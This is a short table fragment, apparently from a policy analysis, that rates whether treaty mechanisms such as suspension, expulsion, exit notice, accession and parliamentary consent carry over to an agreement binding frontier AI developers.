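| Suspension by vote of the other members | Needs change | A tribunal's finding should trigger it automatically |
| No expulsion | Transfers | An expelled developer would be free to race |
| Exit after notice | Needs change | Notice at least as long as rivals need to respond, with inspectors present before it starts |
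| Revoking a notice | Needs change | Allowed, but with longer notice the next time |
| Accession by application | Fails | The law must bind new companies and successors from the day they reach the threshold |
| Consent through voters and parliaments | Fails inside the company | Home-state parliaments approve the treaty, and outsiders sit on the board |
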